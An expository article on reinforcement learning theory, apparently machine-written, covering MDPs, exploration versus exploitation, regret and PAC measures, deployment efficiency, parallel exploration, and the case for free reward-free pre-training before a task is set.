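# The cost of environment interaction in reinforcement learning, and the case for cheap exploration before a reward is known

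## Background: agents, environments, rewards and interactions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act well by trial and error. The agent is a program that makes decisions, such as how to steer a robot, play a video game or treat a series of patients. It acts, observes what happens, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behavior, without anyone showing it the right answer. Since it can learn the consequences of its actions only by acting, most theoretical research studies how few interactions it needs. A smaller body of work examines what changes if interactions are easy to obtain for a while, before anyone has decided what the agent is for. Both lines of work use the same few definitions, which this section introduces with the example of a robot in a small building.

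### A robot in two rooms

Two rooms, each five cells by five, sit side by side, joined by a one-cell doorway in the middle of the wall between them. The robot starts in the bottom-left corner of the left room. A charging point is in the top-right corner of the right room, 14 moves away by the shortest route. Layouts like this have long been common in the field. Precup et al. (1997) used a grid of rooms and hallways, and *Reward-Respecting Subtasks* (2022) has a two-room version with the start in one room and the goal in the other.

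The robot's *state* is the cell it occupies, so there are 51 states. In each state it has four *actions*: up, down, left and right. As in Precup et al., its moves fail 33% of the time. It goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9, and it stays put if a wall is in the way. The *transition probability* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A *transition*, the basic unit of interaction, is a single step in which the agent starts in a state, acts and arrives in a next state.

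The last component is the *reward function*, which scores each transition. Suppose it gives 1 for every step that ends on the charging point and 0 for every other step. States, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state may depend on the current state and action, but not on how the agent got there. Whether this condition holds depends mostly on how the states are defined. If the robot's moves fail more often on a low battery, the state has to include the battery level, which gives 51 states for every level of charge. The same framework applies to many problems besides robots in corridors. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives an example in which the state is a patient's vital signs and the action is a choice of treatment.

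An *episode* is a run of transitions from a start state, and the *horizon*, $H$, is the number of steps in it. If the robot takes 50 steps before somebody carries it back to its corner, then $H = 50$. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses episodes of this kind. Other authors let the process run forever and apply a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so that a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35. Discounting acts roughly like a horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, because rewards much further away than that hardly count.

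A *policy*, $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The rule may involve chance and may depend on how many steps remain in the episode. The *value* of a policy is the total reward an agent can expect from following it. If the robot's moves never failed, the best policy would reach the charging point on step 14, stay in the corner by pushing against the wall, and collect a total reward of 37 by the end of the episode. A best policy still exists when moves can fail, but its value is lower.

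Finding it takes no interaction at all if the transition probabilities and the reward function are known. The method is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the episode. On the last step, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. On any earlier step $h$, it is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of wherever it leads:

$$V_h(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s') \Big]$$

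Here $r(s,a)$ is the average score of a transition that begins with action $a$ in state $s$. Foster and Rakhlin call this the planning problem. Solving it takes computing time but no transitions. The agent needs to interact only because it starts out ignorant of the building, the task or both.

### One environment, many tasks

The reward function describes what somebody wants done in the building, and changing it does not affect the transition probabilities, which describe the building itself. If the owner decides that the robot should guard the doorway instead of charging itself, the walls stay where they are and the wheels slip as often as before. Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019) rely on this in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, which studies tasks that share an environment and differ only in their reward function.

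A quantity known as *occupancy* makes the separation exact. The occupancy $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there. The value of the policy is then a weighted sum:

$$V^\pi = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s,a} d_h^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

The occupancies depend only on the policy and the building, and the task sets only the rewards that weight them. Suppose a policy ends, on average, 12 of its 50 steps on the charging point and 2 in the doorway. Its value is 12 if the task gives a reward of 1 for each step on the charging point, 2 if it gives that reward for the doorway instead, and −2 if it gives a reward of −1 for the doorway. We can calculate all three values without running the robot again. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) uses the discounted version, in which a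 visit at time $t$ counts for $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. We can also recover the policy from the occupancies, because the probability that the agent chooses an action in a state is how often it takes that action there divided by how often it is in that state.

An agent can explore before there is a reward. A log of transitions doesn't include rewards, so the same log can serve any task chosen later. This is useful in practice because, as Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, engineers often arrive at a reward function by trial and error, and collecting new data after each revision is wasteful. The log must still cover the parts of the environment that matter for the task. A log from a robot that stayed in the left room is useless for a task in the right one.

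Jin and colleagues argue that learning the reward function is typically not the bottleneck, even though the agent often has to discover it by acting instead of receiving it as a formula. They reason that an agent has to try each important action many times to learn where it leads, and by then it has also seen enough to learn what reward the action gives.

The line between building and task depends partly on how the problem is set up. In the gridworld of *Reward-Respecting Subtasks*, reaching the goal ends the episode, so moving the goal changes both what happens next and what the agent earns in two cells, the old goal and the new one. The robot above stays in the building after it reaches the charging point, so its task is defined entirely by the reward function.

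### Exploration and exploitation

An agent that does not know its environment can use each step to *exploit*, by taking the action that looks best on the evidence so far, or to *explore*, by taking an action to learn about the environment. Usually one step cannot do both.

The conflict already appears in the *bandit*, a problem with a single state and several actions, whose name comes from the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". Each episode lasts one step: pull a lever, collect a payment, start again. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two levers. Lever 1 always pays 1/2. Lever 2 pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average. Now take a greedy agent, which tries each lever once and from then on pulls whichever has the higher average. With probability 1/4, lever 2 pays nothing on its only trial. Its average is then 0, the average of lever 1 is 1/2, and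 the agent never touches lever 2 again. It loses 1/4 per round, forever: about 250 over a thousand rounds. (Theorists call such a shortfall *regret*.)

Foster and Rakhlin trace the failure to partial feedback. If the machine showed what both levers would have paid in each round, the greedy agent would soon correct its mistake. Since it shows only the payment for the lever pulled, the agent sometimes has to pull the lever that looks worse. A crude fix, called *$\varepsilon$-greedy*, is to act greedily most of the time and at random with some small probability $\varepsilon$. This works tolerably well for bandits. With a sensible choice of $\varepsilon$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, although more careful methods lose less.

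### Why random wandering can fail

In a bandit problem, the agent can pull any lever at any step, but the robot in a building has to reach the right room before it can learn anything about it, and getting there may take many correct choices in a row.

The standard illustration is the combination lock, which *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces back at least to Koenig and Simmons. In Foster and Rakhlin's version, the agent walks along a chain of states with two actions in each. One action moves it a step along the chain, and the other drops it into a dead end for the rest of the episode. The only reward is at the far end, and the agent must choose the right action in all $H$ steps to reach it. An agent that picks at random succeeds with probability $1/2^H$, so on average it needs about a thousand episodes to reach the reward when the chain has 10 steps and more than a billion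 when it has 30.

Making the agent mostly greedy does not help, because before its first success it has no reason to prefer one action over another. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* explains this for Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. If the estimates start at zero and every reward so far has been zero, they all stay at zero. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) credits Whitehead with proving in 1991 that the number of observations an $\varepsilon$-greedy Q-learner needs in such problems grows exponentially with the number of steps from start to goal.

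Yet the lock is easy for an agent that records where each action led, even if it records nothing about reward. The agent avoids actions that led to a dead end, repeats those that did not, and guesses only in states it has never seen. Each guess is wrong half the time, and each wrong guess uses up one episode, so a 30-step lock takes about 16 episodes instead of a billion. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) reaches a similar figure, $(N+1)/2$ episodes on average, for a puzzle in which a diver looks for a chest and each dive lasts $N$ steps.

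Random exploration is sometimes good enough. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) examines when this is so, and finds that it depends largely on whether the agent can undo its moves. In the two rooms, a robot that picks directions at random is as likely to step from one cell to its neighbour as to step back. If nobody returns it to the start, in the long run it spends the same share of its time, 1/51, in every cell, including the far corner. In grids like this, the time it takes to try every action in every state grows only as a polynomial in the number of states and actions, although narrow doorways slow exploration down. Liu and Brunskill contrast this with a chain in which one action moves forward and the other sends the agent back to the start. There the long-run share of time halves with each step along the chain, and random exploration takes on the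 order of $2^n$ steps to reach the end of a chain of length $n$. A policy that always moves forward gets there in $n$ steps, but random exploration takes far longer because a single mistake undoes all earlier progress. They see the same structure in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is notoriously hard for learning agents, where death sends the player back to the start.

Short episodes, like trapdoors, can make random moves very unlikely to reach the goal. If the robot's horizon is cut from 50 steps to 14, it reaches the charging point only if every move takes it closer. Only 225 of the $4^{14}$ equally likely sequences of random moves do this, so fewer than one episode in a million succeeds. If the building grows and the horizon still allows only the shortest routes, the probability of success falls exponentially. In such cases, a random walk takes exponential time to reach a distant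 corner.

Researchers still use locks as tests. *ReversedQ* (2026) includes a lock with two branches, one ending in a reward of 0.25 and the other in a reward of 1. The agent's first action commits it to a branch, and any later mistake rules out the reward for that episode. An agent that finds the smaller reward first also faces the greedy gambler's problem. It is less clear how often real problems look like this. Foster and Rakhlin, who devote much of a monograph to exploration, concede that nobody really knows how much deliberate exploration matters in practice, or in which domains.

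Still, the agent with the notes didn't need a reward until the final step of solving its lock, and it could have mapped the whole chain without one. So an agent can do at least some of its learning before there is a reward to maximise. If interaction cost nothing for a while, and nobody had yet set a task, what should an agent do with the time?

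## How standard analyses charge for each interaction

Theorists usually count exploration against a learning algorithm when they evaluate it, but they do so in several ways. An algorithm can do well on one measure and badly on another, so saying that interaction is costly means little without specifying the measure.

### Reward, episodes and mistakes

*Cumulative regret* charges for reward forgone. In a bandit, let $\mu^*$ be the average payment of the best action and $\mu_{I_t}$ the average payment of the action the agent picks in round $t$. After $n$ rounds the regret is

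$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - \mu_{I_t}) = \sum_i \Delta_i\, T_i(n)$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the best action and action $i$, and $T_i(n)$ is the number of times the agent has picked action $i$. In a problem with many states, the sum runs over episodes, and each term is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the agent used.

A round spent on the best action adds nothing to regret, so an agent could act for a million rounds with zero regret. Regret therefore measures the loss from bad choices, not the amount of interaction. The overview *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) presents regret minimization as the formal version of using little data. That is fair while the agent is ignorant, because most of its choices are then poor, but not once it has learned to act well.

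*Sample complexity* is the number of episodes an agent needs before it can output, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, for a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$. It counts every episode equally, whether the agent does well or badly in it. Such a guarantee is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Kakade's thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), is devoted to how much data an agent must collect. If the transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode, the worst case is about $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for $S$ states, $A$ actions and horizon $H$, according to the review of earlier results in *Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021). For the robot in the two rooms, with 51 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 50, this comes to 510,000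 episodes for a policy within one unit of reward of the best, leaving out constants and logarithms. This figure is for the hardest environment of that size, and an ordinary pair of rooms should need far fewer episodes.

Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, use another measure, which they take from Kakade. It charges for each step the agent takes with a poor policy. Step $t$ counts if

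$$V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t) < V^*(s_t) - \varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{A}_t$ is the algorithm's policy at that moment, $s_t$ is the state it is in and $V^*$ is the value of the best policy. An algorithm is *PAC-MDP* if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the count never exceeds some polynomial in $S$, $A$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Steps with a good policy are free, and there is no training period with an end. The agent may make its mistakes in the first minute or years later, and a disastrous step counts the same as one that only just misses the mark.

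Suppose two agents each run for 100,000 episodes. The first falls 20 units of reward short of the optimal policy in each of its first 1,000 episodes and matches it after that. The second falls half a unit short in every episode. Their cumulative regrets are 20,000 and 50,000, so the first agent did better by this measure. But if we count the episodes that fall more than $\varepsilon = 1$ unit short, the first agent has 1,000 and the second has none.

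Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, object to both PAC guarantees and regret as measures. An algorithm with a PAC guarantee may fall short of the optimal return by $\varepsilon/2$ in every episode. An algorithm with low regret may make the worst possible mistake infinitely often, provided the mistakes become rare enough. In drug treatment, regret does not distinguish between a few patients with severe complications and many with mild side effects.

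They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee, on every bandit with two actions, both a finite number of mistakes for small $\varepsilon$ and an expected regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. To keep to a fixed number of mistakes, the agent must eventually stop trying the action that looks worse. There is some chance that this action is actually the better one, in which case the agent's loss grows with every round. Their remedy, *Uniform-PAC*, limits the number of mistakes at every accuracy $\varepsilon$ simultaneously. It implies both a PAC guarantee and a regret bound that holds with high probability. This does not contradict the impossibility result, which concerns regret averaged over all runs, including those where the high-probability bound fails.

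### Patients and face cream

How an analysis should count each interaction depends on who suffers from a bad choice. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) compares two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, every participant is ill, and the test is also the treatment. A patient who receives the worse drug gets worse care, so the trial should keep cumulative regret low. A company testing several formulas for a cosmetic cream takes a harmless measurement, such as skin moisture, and sells one product afterwards. The company cares about how good that product is, and trying a poor formula along the way does no more harm than trying a good one.

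For the second case they use *simple regret*. The agent tries actions for $n$ rounds, then recommends an action $J_n$, and its score is

$$r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}$$

Exploration does not reduce the reward in this setting, although the number of rounds is still limited. The idea came from computer Go. A program that simulates possible continuations before it moves uses as much processor time on a bad line of play as on a good one. Yet the programs of the time chose which lines to simulate with methods designed to keep cumulative regret low.

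The bandit problem also began in medicine. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces it to a 1933 paper by Thompson on choosing a treatment for the next patient. Its modern examples include choosing an advertisement for the next visitor to a website and a route for the next packet through a network. In all of these, the learner is already in use while it learns, so the outcome for each patient, visitor or packet counts.

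Steier instead argues that settings such as clinical trials call for a PAC guarantee, because a trial can't give patients a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges. But that kind of guarantee covers only the final policy and doesn't limit harm to the patients enrolled before then, so cumulative regret is a closer fit for them. Steier's argument works better for his other example, a policy learned from hospital records, because nobody has to follow that policy until it has passed the test.

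The argument for counting poor steps is that a working agent has no separate training phase, so it has to perform well while it learns. Strehl and colleagues regard a fast learner as one that acts poorly as few times as possible, and they point out that maximizing reward from the first step is intractable in all but special cases. Under their measure, an agent may take a limited number of poor steps but must act near-optimally on all the others.

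### Optimism, and what it leaves unexplored

When every poor choice reduces the total reward, an agent should explore an action only as long as that action might still be the best. The standard way to do this is *optimism under uncertainty*. The agent considers all the environments consistent with its data, picks the one in which it could earn the most, and does what would be best there. It then either earns a high reward or gets data that lower its estimate of what it can earn.

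In a bandit, this becomes a simple rule called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". In each round $t$, the agent picks the action with the highest score

$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{2\,T_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average payment from action $i$ so far, $T_i$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $\alpha$ sets how much it explores. Suppose that $\alpha = 2$ and that 10,000 rounds have passed. One action has paid 0.6 on average over 9,500 tries, so its score is 0.631. The other has paid 0.5 over 500 tries and scores 0.636. The agent therefore tries the action that looks worse. If the average stays at 0.5, about 36 more tries bring its score below that of the rival, and the agent goes back.

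The same principle works in environments with many states. R-MAX, one of the algorithms that Strehl and colleagues analyze, first assigns every action in every state the highest value the rewards allow, and corrects that value only after the agent has tried the action there often enough. A robot running R-MAX heads for the doorway because everything in the room beyond still has an inflated value. Inflated values also lead an agent through a combination lock.

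Suppose an agent chooses between two actions for a million rounds. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, so each use of the worse action adds 0.1 to the expected regret. If the agent tries both equally often, it uses the worse one 500,000 times and its expected regret is 50,000.

A theorem that Lai and Robbins published in 1985 gives the least that a good strategy can get away with. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi state it for actions that pay 1 or 0. If there are two of them, and the better one pays with probability $b$ and the worse one with probability $a$, the expected regret over a large number of rounds $n$ is at least about

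$$\frac{b-a}{D(a,b)}\,\ln n, \qquad D(a,b) = a\,\big(\ln a - \ln b\big) + (1-a)\,\big(\ln(1-a) - \ln(1-b)\big)$$

The quantity $D(a,b)$ measures how quickly the results of an action that gives a reward with probability $a$ show that the probability is not $b$. $D(0.5, 0.6)$ is about 0.0204, and the natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8. Dividing 13.8 by 0.0204 gives about 677 tries of the worse action. Each try loses 0.1 in expected reward, so the regret is about 68.

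The agent needs 677 tries to rule out the possibility that the worse action's true average reward is slightly above 0.6 and its results so far were unlucky. After $m$ tries, the evidence against that possibility typically amounts to odds of about $e^{0.0204m}$ to 1. If the agent wrongly stops trying the action, it loses some reward in nearly all of the million rounds, so it has to keep trying it until the odds are about a million to one, which happens at $m = 677$.

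The theorem describes the limit as the number of rounds grows, so 68 is only a guide for a million rounds. It also covers only strategies that do well on every problem of this type. This excludes an agent that always picks the first action, which has no regret if that action is better but a regret of 100,000 if the other one is. UCB does not reach the lower bound. With $\alpha = 3$, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey bounds its regret at about 832. A refined version called KL-UCB matches the lower bound in the limit.

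The penalty has therefore cut exploration of the worse action from half a million tries to several hundred. This works very well if the only question is which action has the higher average reward, but it leaves the agent knowing much less about the worse action. The standard error of its estimate for that action is about 0.019 after 677 tries, compared with about 0.0007 after 500,000. An agent that expected a different question later would have had reason to collect more data.

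### Less regret now, a worse recommendation later

Low cumulative regret helps the agent make a good final recommendation. If the agent recommends each action with a probability equal to the share of rounds it spent on that action, its expected simple regret equals its expected cumulative regret divided by the number of rounds, $n$. This does not mean that the best strategy for minimizing cumulative regret is also the best for minimizing simple regret.

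It isn't. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz prove that a smaller guaranteed cumulative regret forces a larger simple regret. Suppose a strategy keeps its expected cumulative regret below a constant times some function $g(n)$ on every bandit whose actions pay 1 or 0. Then take any three or more such actions, with payment probabilities that all differ and are all below 1. For some order of these actions there is a constant $D$ such that

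$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,g(n)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best action and any other. The order matters because a strategy that always recommends the first action on the list is right whenever the best action happens to come first.

The proof turns on an unlucky run in which the best and the worst action have both paid nothing so far:

1. Imagine a different bandit in which the best action really does pay nothing. The second-best action is now the right one, and a strategy with low regret can try the worthless action only about $g(n)$ times, up to a constant.
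2. In the real bandit, the best action can look exactly like this. Each try pays nothing with probability $1-\mu_1$, where $\mu_1$ is its true payment probability. The chance that every try fails is therefore at least $(1-\mu_1)$ raised to a power proportional to $g(n)$.
3. The same reasoning applies to the worst action. Trying it is a mistake too, since the second-best action pays more. (This step needs a third action in between, so the theorem does not cover bandits with two.)
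4. When both have paid nothing, the agent has no evidence to tell them apart. Swap their places on the list, and its recommendation misses the best action with probability at least one half, on average over the two orders. Each miss costs at least $\Delta$.

Multiplying these probabilities gives the bound. A strategy that tries an action less often makes such an unlucky run more likely.

For UCB, $g(n)$ is $\ln n$, and $e^{-D\ln n}$ equals $n^{-D}$, so the error can shrink only polynomially. An agent that tries all $K$ actions equally often and recommends the one with the best average has a simple regret of at most $\sum_i \Delta_i e^{-\Delta_i^2 \lfloor n/K \rfloor}$, which shrinks exponentially. Doubling the rounds divides an error by four if it falls as $n^{-2}$, but roughly squares it if it falls exponentially, turning one in a thousand into one in a million.

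The paper presents this as a result for large $n$. With a small or moderate number of rounds, UCB can make the better recommendation, because equal sampling tries hopeless actions as often as those that might be best. If we ask only for a guarantee that covers every possible set of rewards, the two methods are almost equal, each with an error of about $\sqrt{K/n}$ up to logarithmic factors.

Even when the theorem applies, the simple regret may be too small to matter in practice. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, Bubeck and colleagues' bound for a slightly more exploratory version of UCB, with $\alpha = 3$, puts the simple regret below $10^{-22}$ after a million rounds.

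The conflict is worse when some states are hard to reach. Wagenmaker and colleagues give an example with three states. In the starting state, the best action almost always leads to state 1 but leads to state 2 with a small probability $p$. A worse action always leads to state 2. An agent with low regret mostly takes the best action, so it rarely sees state 2. If the best action in state 2 is better than the next one by $\Delta_2$, learning which is best takes about $1/\Delta_2^2$ visits, and therefore about $1/(p\Delta_2^2)$ episodes for this agent. An agent that doesn't need to collect reward can take the worse action every time and finish in about $1/\Delta_2^2$ episodes. With $p = 0.001$ and $\Delta_2 = 0.1$, that is 100 episodes instead of 100,000, leaving out constants.

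How much this matters depends on what the agent is for. A wrong choice in state 2 loses 0.1, but the best policy gets there only once in a thousand episodes, so the average loss is 0.0001 per episode. Someone with this one task could ignore the mistake, unless they might later set a task in state 2. Wagenmaker and colleagues also acknowledge that low-regret algorithms are as good as any in the worst case. If you run one for enough episodes and pick one of its policies at random, the number of episodes needed matches the best possible rate. But in particular environments, they argue, deliberate exploration can take far fewer episodes than the worst case suggests. *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (2022) extends this argument to linear MDPs, environments whose transitions and rewards depend linearly on $d$ known features. There,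 low-regret algorithms can need at least $d$ times as many episodes as a method that plans its exploration.

Some problems fall between the two extremes. *On the Benefits of Free Exploration for Regret Minimization in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hou, Zhong and Tan, 2026) studies one in which regret starts to count only after a budget of free rounds.

### Deployments and resets

None of the measures so far counts how often the agent changes its policy. UCB may switch actions at any round, and many algorithms for larger problems revise their policy after every step. In practice, these changes can be more of a burden than the interactions themselves. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, point out that in health care, education or robotics somebody may have to check each new policy before it runs. They propose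 counting *deployments*, the number of different policies that collect data. An agent that deploys $I$ policies and collects $B$ transitions with each uses $I \times B$ samples but only $I$ deployments.

One algorithm can need fewer transitions than another but more deployments. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that needs relatively few transitions, updates its policy after every one, and so uses between 100,000 and a million deployments on common benchmarks. Matsushima and colleagues' method, BREMEN, learned to control four simulated robots in 5 to 10 deployments of 100,000 or 200,000 transitions each. Between deployments, it fits several models of the environment to all the data so far. It then starts from a copy of the policy that collected the latest batch and improves it in small steps on simulated experience. Existing methods limited to the same number of deployments often made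 hardly any progress. With no such limit, however, soft actor-critic needed substantially fewer transitions than BREMEN.

Theorists count policy changes in two ways, both described in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021). In the *batch* model, the agent fixes in advance the episodes at which it may change its policy, and theorists count the batches. In the *rare switching* model, the agent may change its policy at any time, and they count the changes. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) proves that an agent must make on the order of $HSA$ switches, counted separately for each state and step, for its regret to grow more slowly than the number of episodes. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, describe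 methods that limit policy changes as a middle ground between learning from a fixed data set and learning with unlimited revisions.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, study the minimum number of deployments an agent needs. Each deployment may collect a large batch of episodes, but all batches have the same size, which may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without the polynomial limit the question would be trivial, because an agent could try exponentially many policies in a single deployment. For linear MDPs, they prove that the agent needs at least on the order of $dH$ deployments if each policy must be deterministic, and about $H$, up to a logarithmic factor, if policies may be randomized. They also give algorithms that nearly match both lower bounds.

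The horizon matters because an agent has to get through the early steps well before it can gather much data about later ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a treatment in several stages. If the first stage does not work, patients may drop out, and the doctors learn little about the second. BREMEN's 5 to 10 deployments are consistent with the lower bound, which describes the hardest environments, those that resemble combination locks. Teaching a simulated robot to run is an easier problem.

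The number of deployments is a poor measure for an agent that is trying to keep cumulative regret low. The usual target is a regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. The agent chooses its first policy without any data and may lose reward throughout the first deployment, so that deployment can't last much longer than $\sqrt{T}$ steps. If all deployments must be equally long, the agent needs about $\sqrt{T}$ of them, or a thousand for a million steps. *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) makes this argument. The measure works much better for an agent that is only exploring, because reward lost during a long first deployment doesn't count.

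*Resets* are easy to overlook because the usual definition of an episode includes one. Sample complexity measured in episodes counts the robot's 50 steps and the trip back to its corner as one unit. Strehl and colleagues credit Fiechter, in 1994, with the first proof that an agent can learn efficiently, and that proof assumed an action that returns the agent to the start. Later algorithms, including R-MAX, don't need such an action. The measure Strehl and colleagues use suits the harder setting without resets because it counts steps along one unbroken path.

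### Rounds of parallel exploration

If transitions are easy to collect, an obvious plan is to run many copies of the agent in parallel. The scarce unit is then the *round*, in which all copies act, pool their data, and receive new policies for the next round.

For bandits, a few batches are usually enough. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) shows that the number of batches needed to find the best action grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples the problem requires. But according to *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026), an agent that carries only about $\log T$ bits from one batch to the next needs as many batches as there are actions, up to a logarithmic factor, to reach the best worst-case regret. This is because it has to learn roughly one bit about each action and can carry only a few bits between batches.

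Long horizons are a more basic obstacle. A single agent that keeps notes needs about 16 episodes to solve the 30-step combination lock, because each episode builds on the last. If a million agents instead try different action sequences at the same time, about half of those remaining fail at each step, so only about one is left after 20 steps. The chance that any of them reaches the end is about one in a thousand. A second round would almost certainly succeed if every agent started with the 20 or so correct actions found in the first.

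Barnea, Levy and Mansour (2026), in *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration*, turn this into a general result. Their agents see no rewards and try to learn the transition probabilities well enough to plan for any reward function. With $\rho$ rounds, the number of agents per round must be at least on the order of

$$\frac{A^{(H-1)/\rho}}{\rho}$$

The proof uses a lock with a random combination. In each round, $m$ agents can find only about $\log_A m$ further actions of the combination, where $A$ is the number of available actions, however they divide the work. With four actions and a horizon of 31, the bound, leaving out the constant, is about $10^{18}$ agents for one round, 350,000 for three and 6 for ten.

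A polynomial number of agents is enough if there are as many rounds as steps in an episode. Barnea and colleagues' algorithm uses round $i$ to learn the transitions at step $i$. For each state, it uses the model built so far to compute the policy most likely to reach that state at that step, then sends agents there to try each action. It skips states that even the best policy would hardly ever reach, since errors there barely affect any policy's value. This takes about $S^6H^6A/\varepsilon^2$ agents in every round, whereas the best method for a single agent needs about $S^2H^3A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in total. Whether parallel exploration has to use so many more episodes is an open question.

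The agents can use half as many rounds by treating two consecutive steps as one step with $A^2$ possible actions, but this needs roughly $A$ times as many agents. So $H$ rounds is not a sharp threshold. However, the number of agents grows exponentially with $H/\rho$, so a few rounds can't replace a long sequence of them, even if each transition is free.

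## Removing the charge for a first phase without reward

Nearly all the measures in the previous section charge every step equally. Hansen and colleagues depart from this in a short passage of their 2019 paper. They note that researchers usually assume every transition has a cost while the agent learns, so the agent has to find a good policy quickly. They propose that this cost matters only once rewards appear. Until then the agent is "essentially free to interact with the environment as much as desired", and its goal is to collect information that will speed up the rewarded phase.

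### A cost function with two phases

Suppose the agent takes $M$ transitions in the pre-training phase, where it sees no reward, and then $N$ transitions in the task phase, where it does. The cost of transition $t$ is

$$c(t) = \begin{cases} c_0 & t \le M \\ c_1 & M < t \le M+N \end{cases}$$

and the total is $c_0M + c_1N$. The usual assumption is that $c_0 = c_1$. Hansen and colleagues set $c_0 = 0$ and keep $c_1$ positive.

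In their experiments on Atari games, $M$ is 250 million and $N$ is 100,000, so the agent takes 2,500 uncounted steps for every step that counts. If all steps counted equally, pre-training would make up almost the entire total and the protocol would look absurd. Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, state the problem in the same general form, with $M$ steps without reward followed by a task to solve within $N$ steps, where $N$ is much smaller than $M$.

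A price of exactly zero is an idealization. Hansen and colleagues have in mind situations where unstructured interaction, with the environment itself or a closely related one, is relatively inexpensive. If $c_0$ is small but positive, the number of tasks that share the pre-training becomes important. Let $N_0$ be the number of rewarded steps an agent needs per task without pre-training, and $N$ the number it needs with it. For $K$ tasks, pre-training pays if

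$$c_0 M < K\,c_1\,(N_0 - N)$$

Suppose an agent starting from scratch would need 10 million rewarded steps to do as well as the pre-trained agent in the Atari experiments. With $M$ and $N$ from those experiments, pre-training for a single task lowers the total cost only if an unrewarded step costs less than 4% of a rewarded one. If 25 such tasks share the pre-training, it almost breaks even when both kinds of step cost the same. Steier likewise treats unrewarded exploration as an upfront cost that later tasks share.

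### Free steps and hidden rewards

The protocol of Hansen and colleagues makes two changes to the usual setup during its exploration phase. It doesn't count the agent's interactions with the environment, and it doesn't show the agent any rewards. Either change can be made without the other.

| | The agent sees rewards | The agent sees no rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploration counts as a cost** | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Reward-free exploration with a count of episodes, as in Steier |
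| **Exploration is free** | Bandits with free rounds, as in Hou and colleagues | Unrewarded pre-training, as in Hansen and colleagues |

A good reason to explore without a reward often doesn't show that exploration is cheap. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) gives three reasons: designers may write the reward function after the data are collected, several tasks may share one environment, and reward feedback may be costly or unavailable during interaction. The first two don't lower the cost of a robot's steps. The third makes a step without reward feedback cheaper than a step with it, but only by the cost of the feedback.

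The first phase is "free" only in terms of reward. The company in the cosmetics trial loses no reward by testing a poor formula, but it still has to pay for the tests. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) describes this cost as a limited budget of resources.

In a bandit, the two relaxations have completely different effects. Take the two levers from before, which give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5, and suppose regret counts only in the million rounds after a free phase. If the agent sees its rewards in the free phase, it can try each lever 1,000 times and use the one with the higher average from then on. The chance that it picks the wrong lever is about three in a million, by the normal approximation. A wrong pick adds 100,000 to the regret, so the expected regret is about 0.3, compared with about 68 for a good strategy without free rounds.

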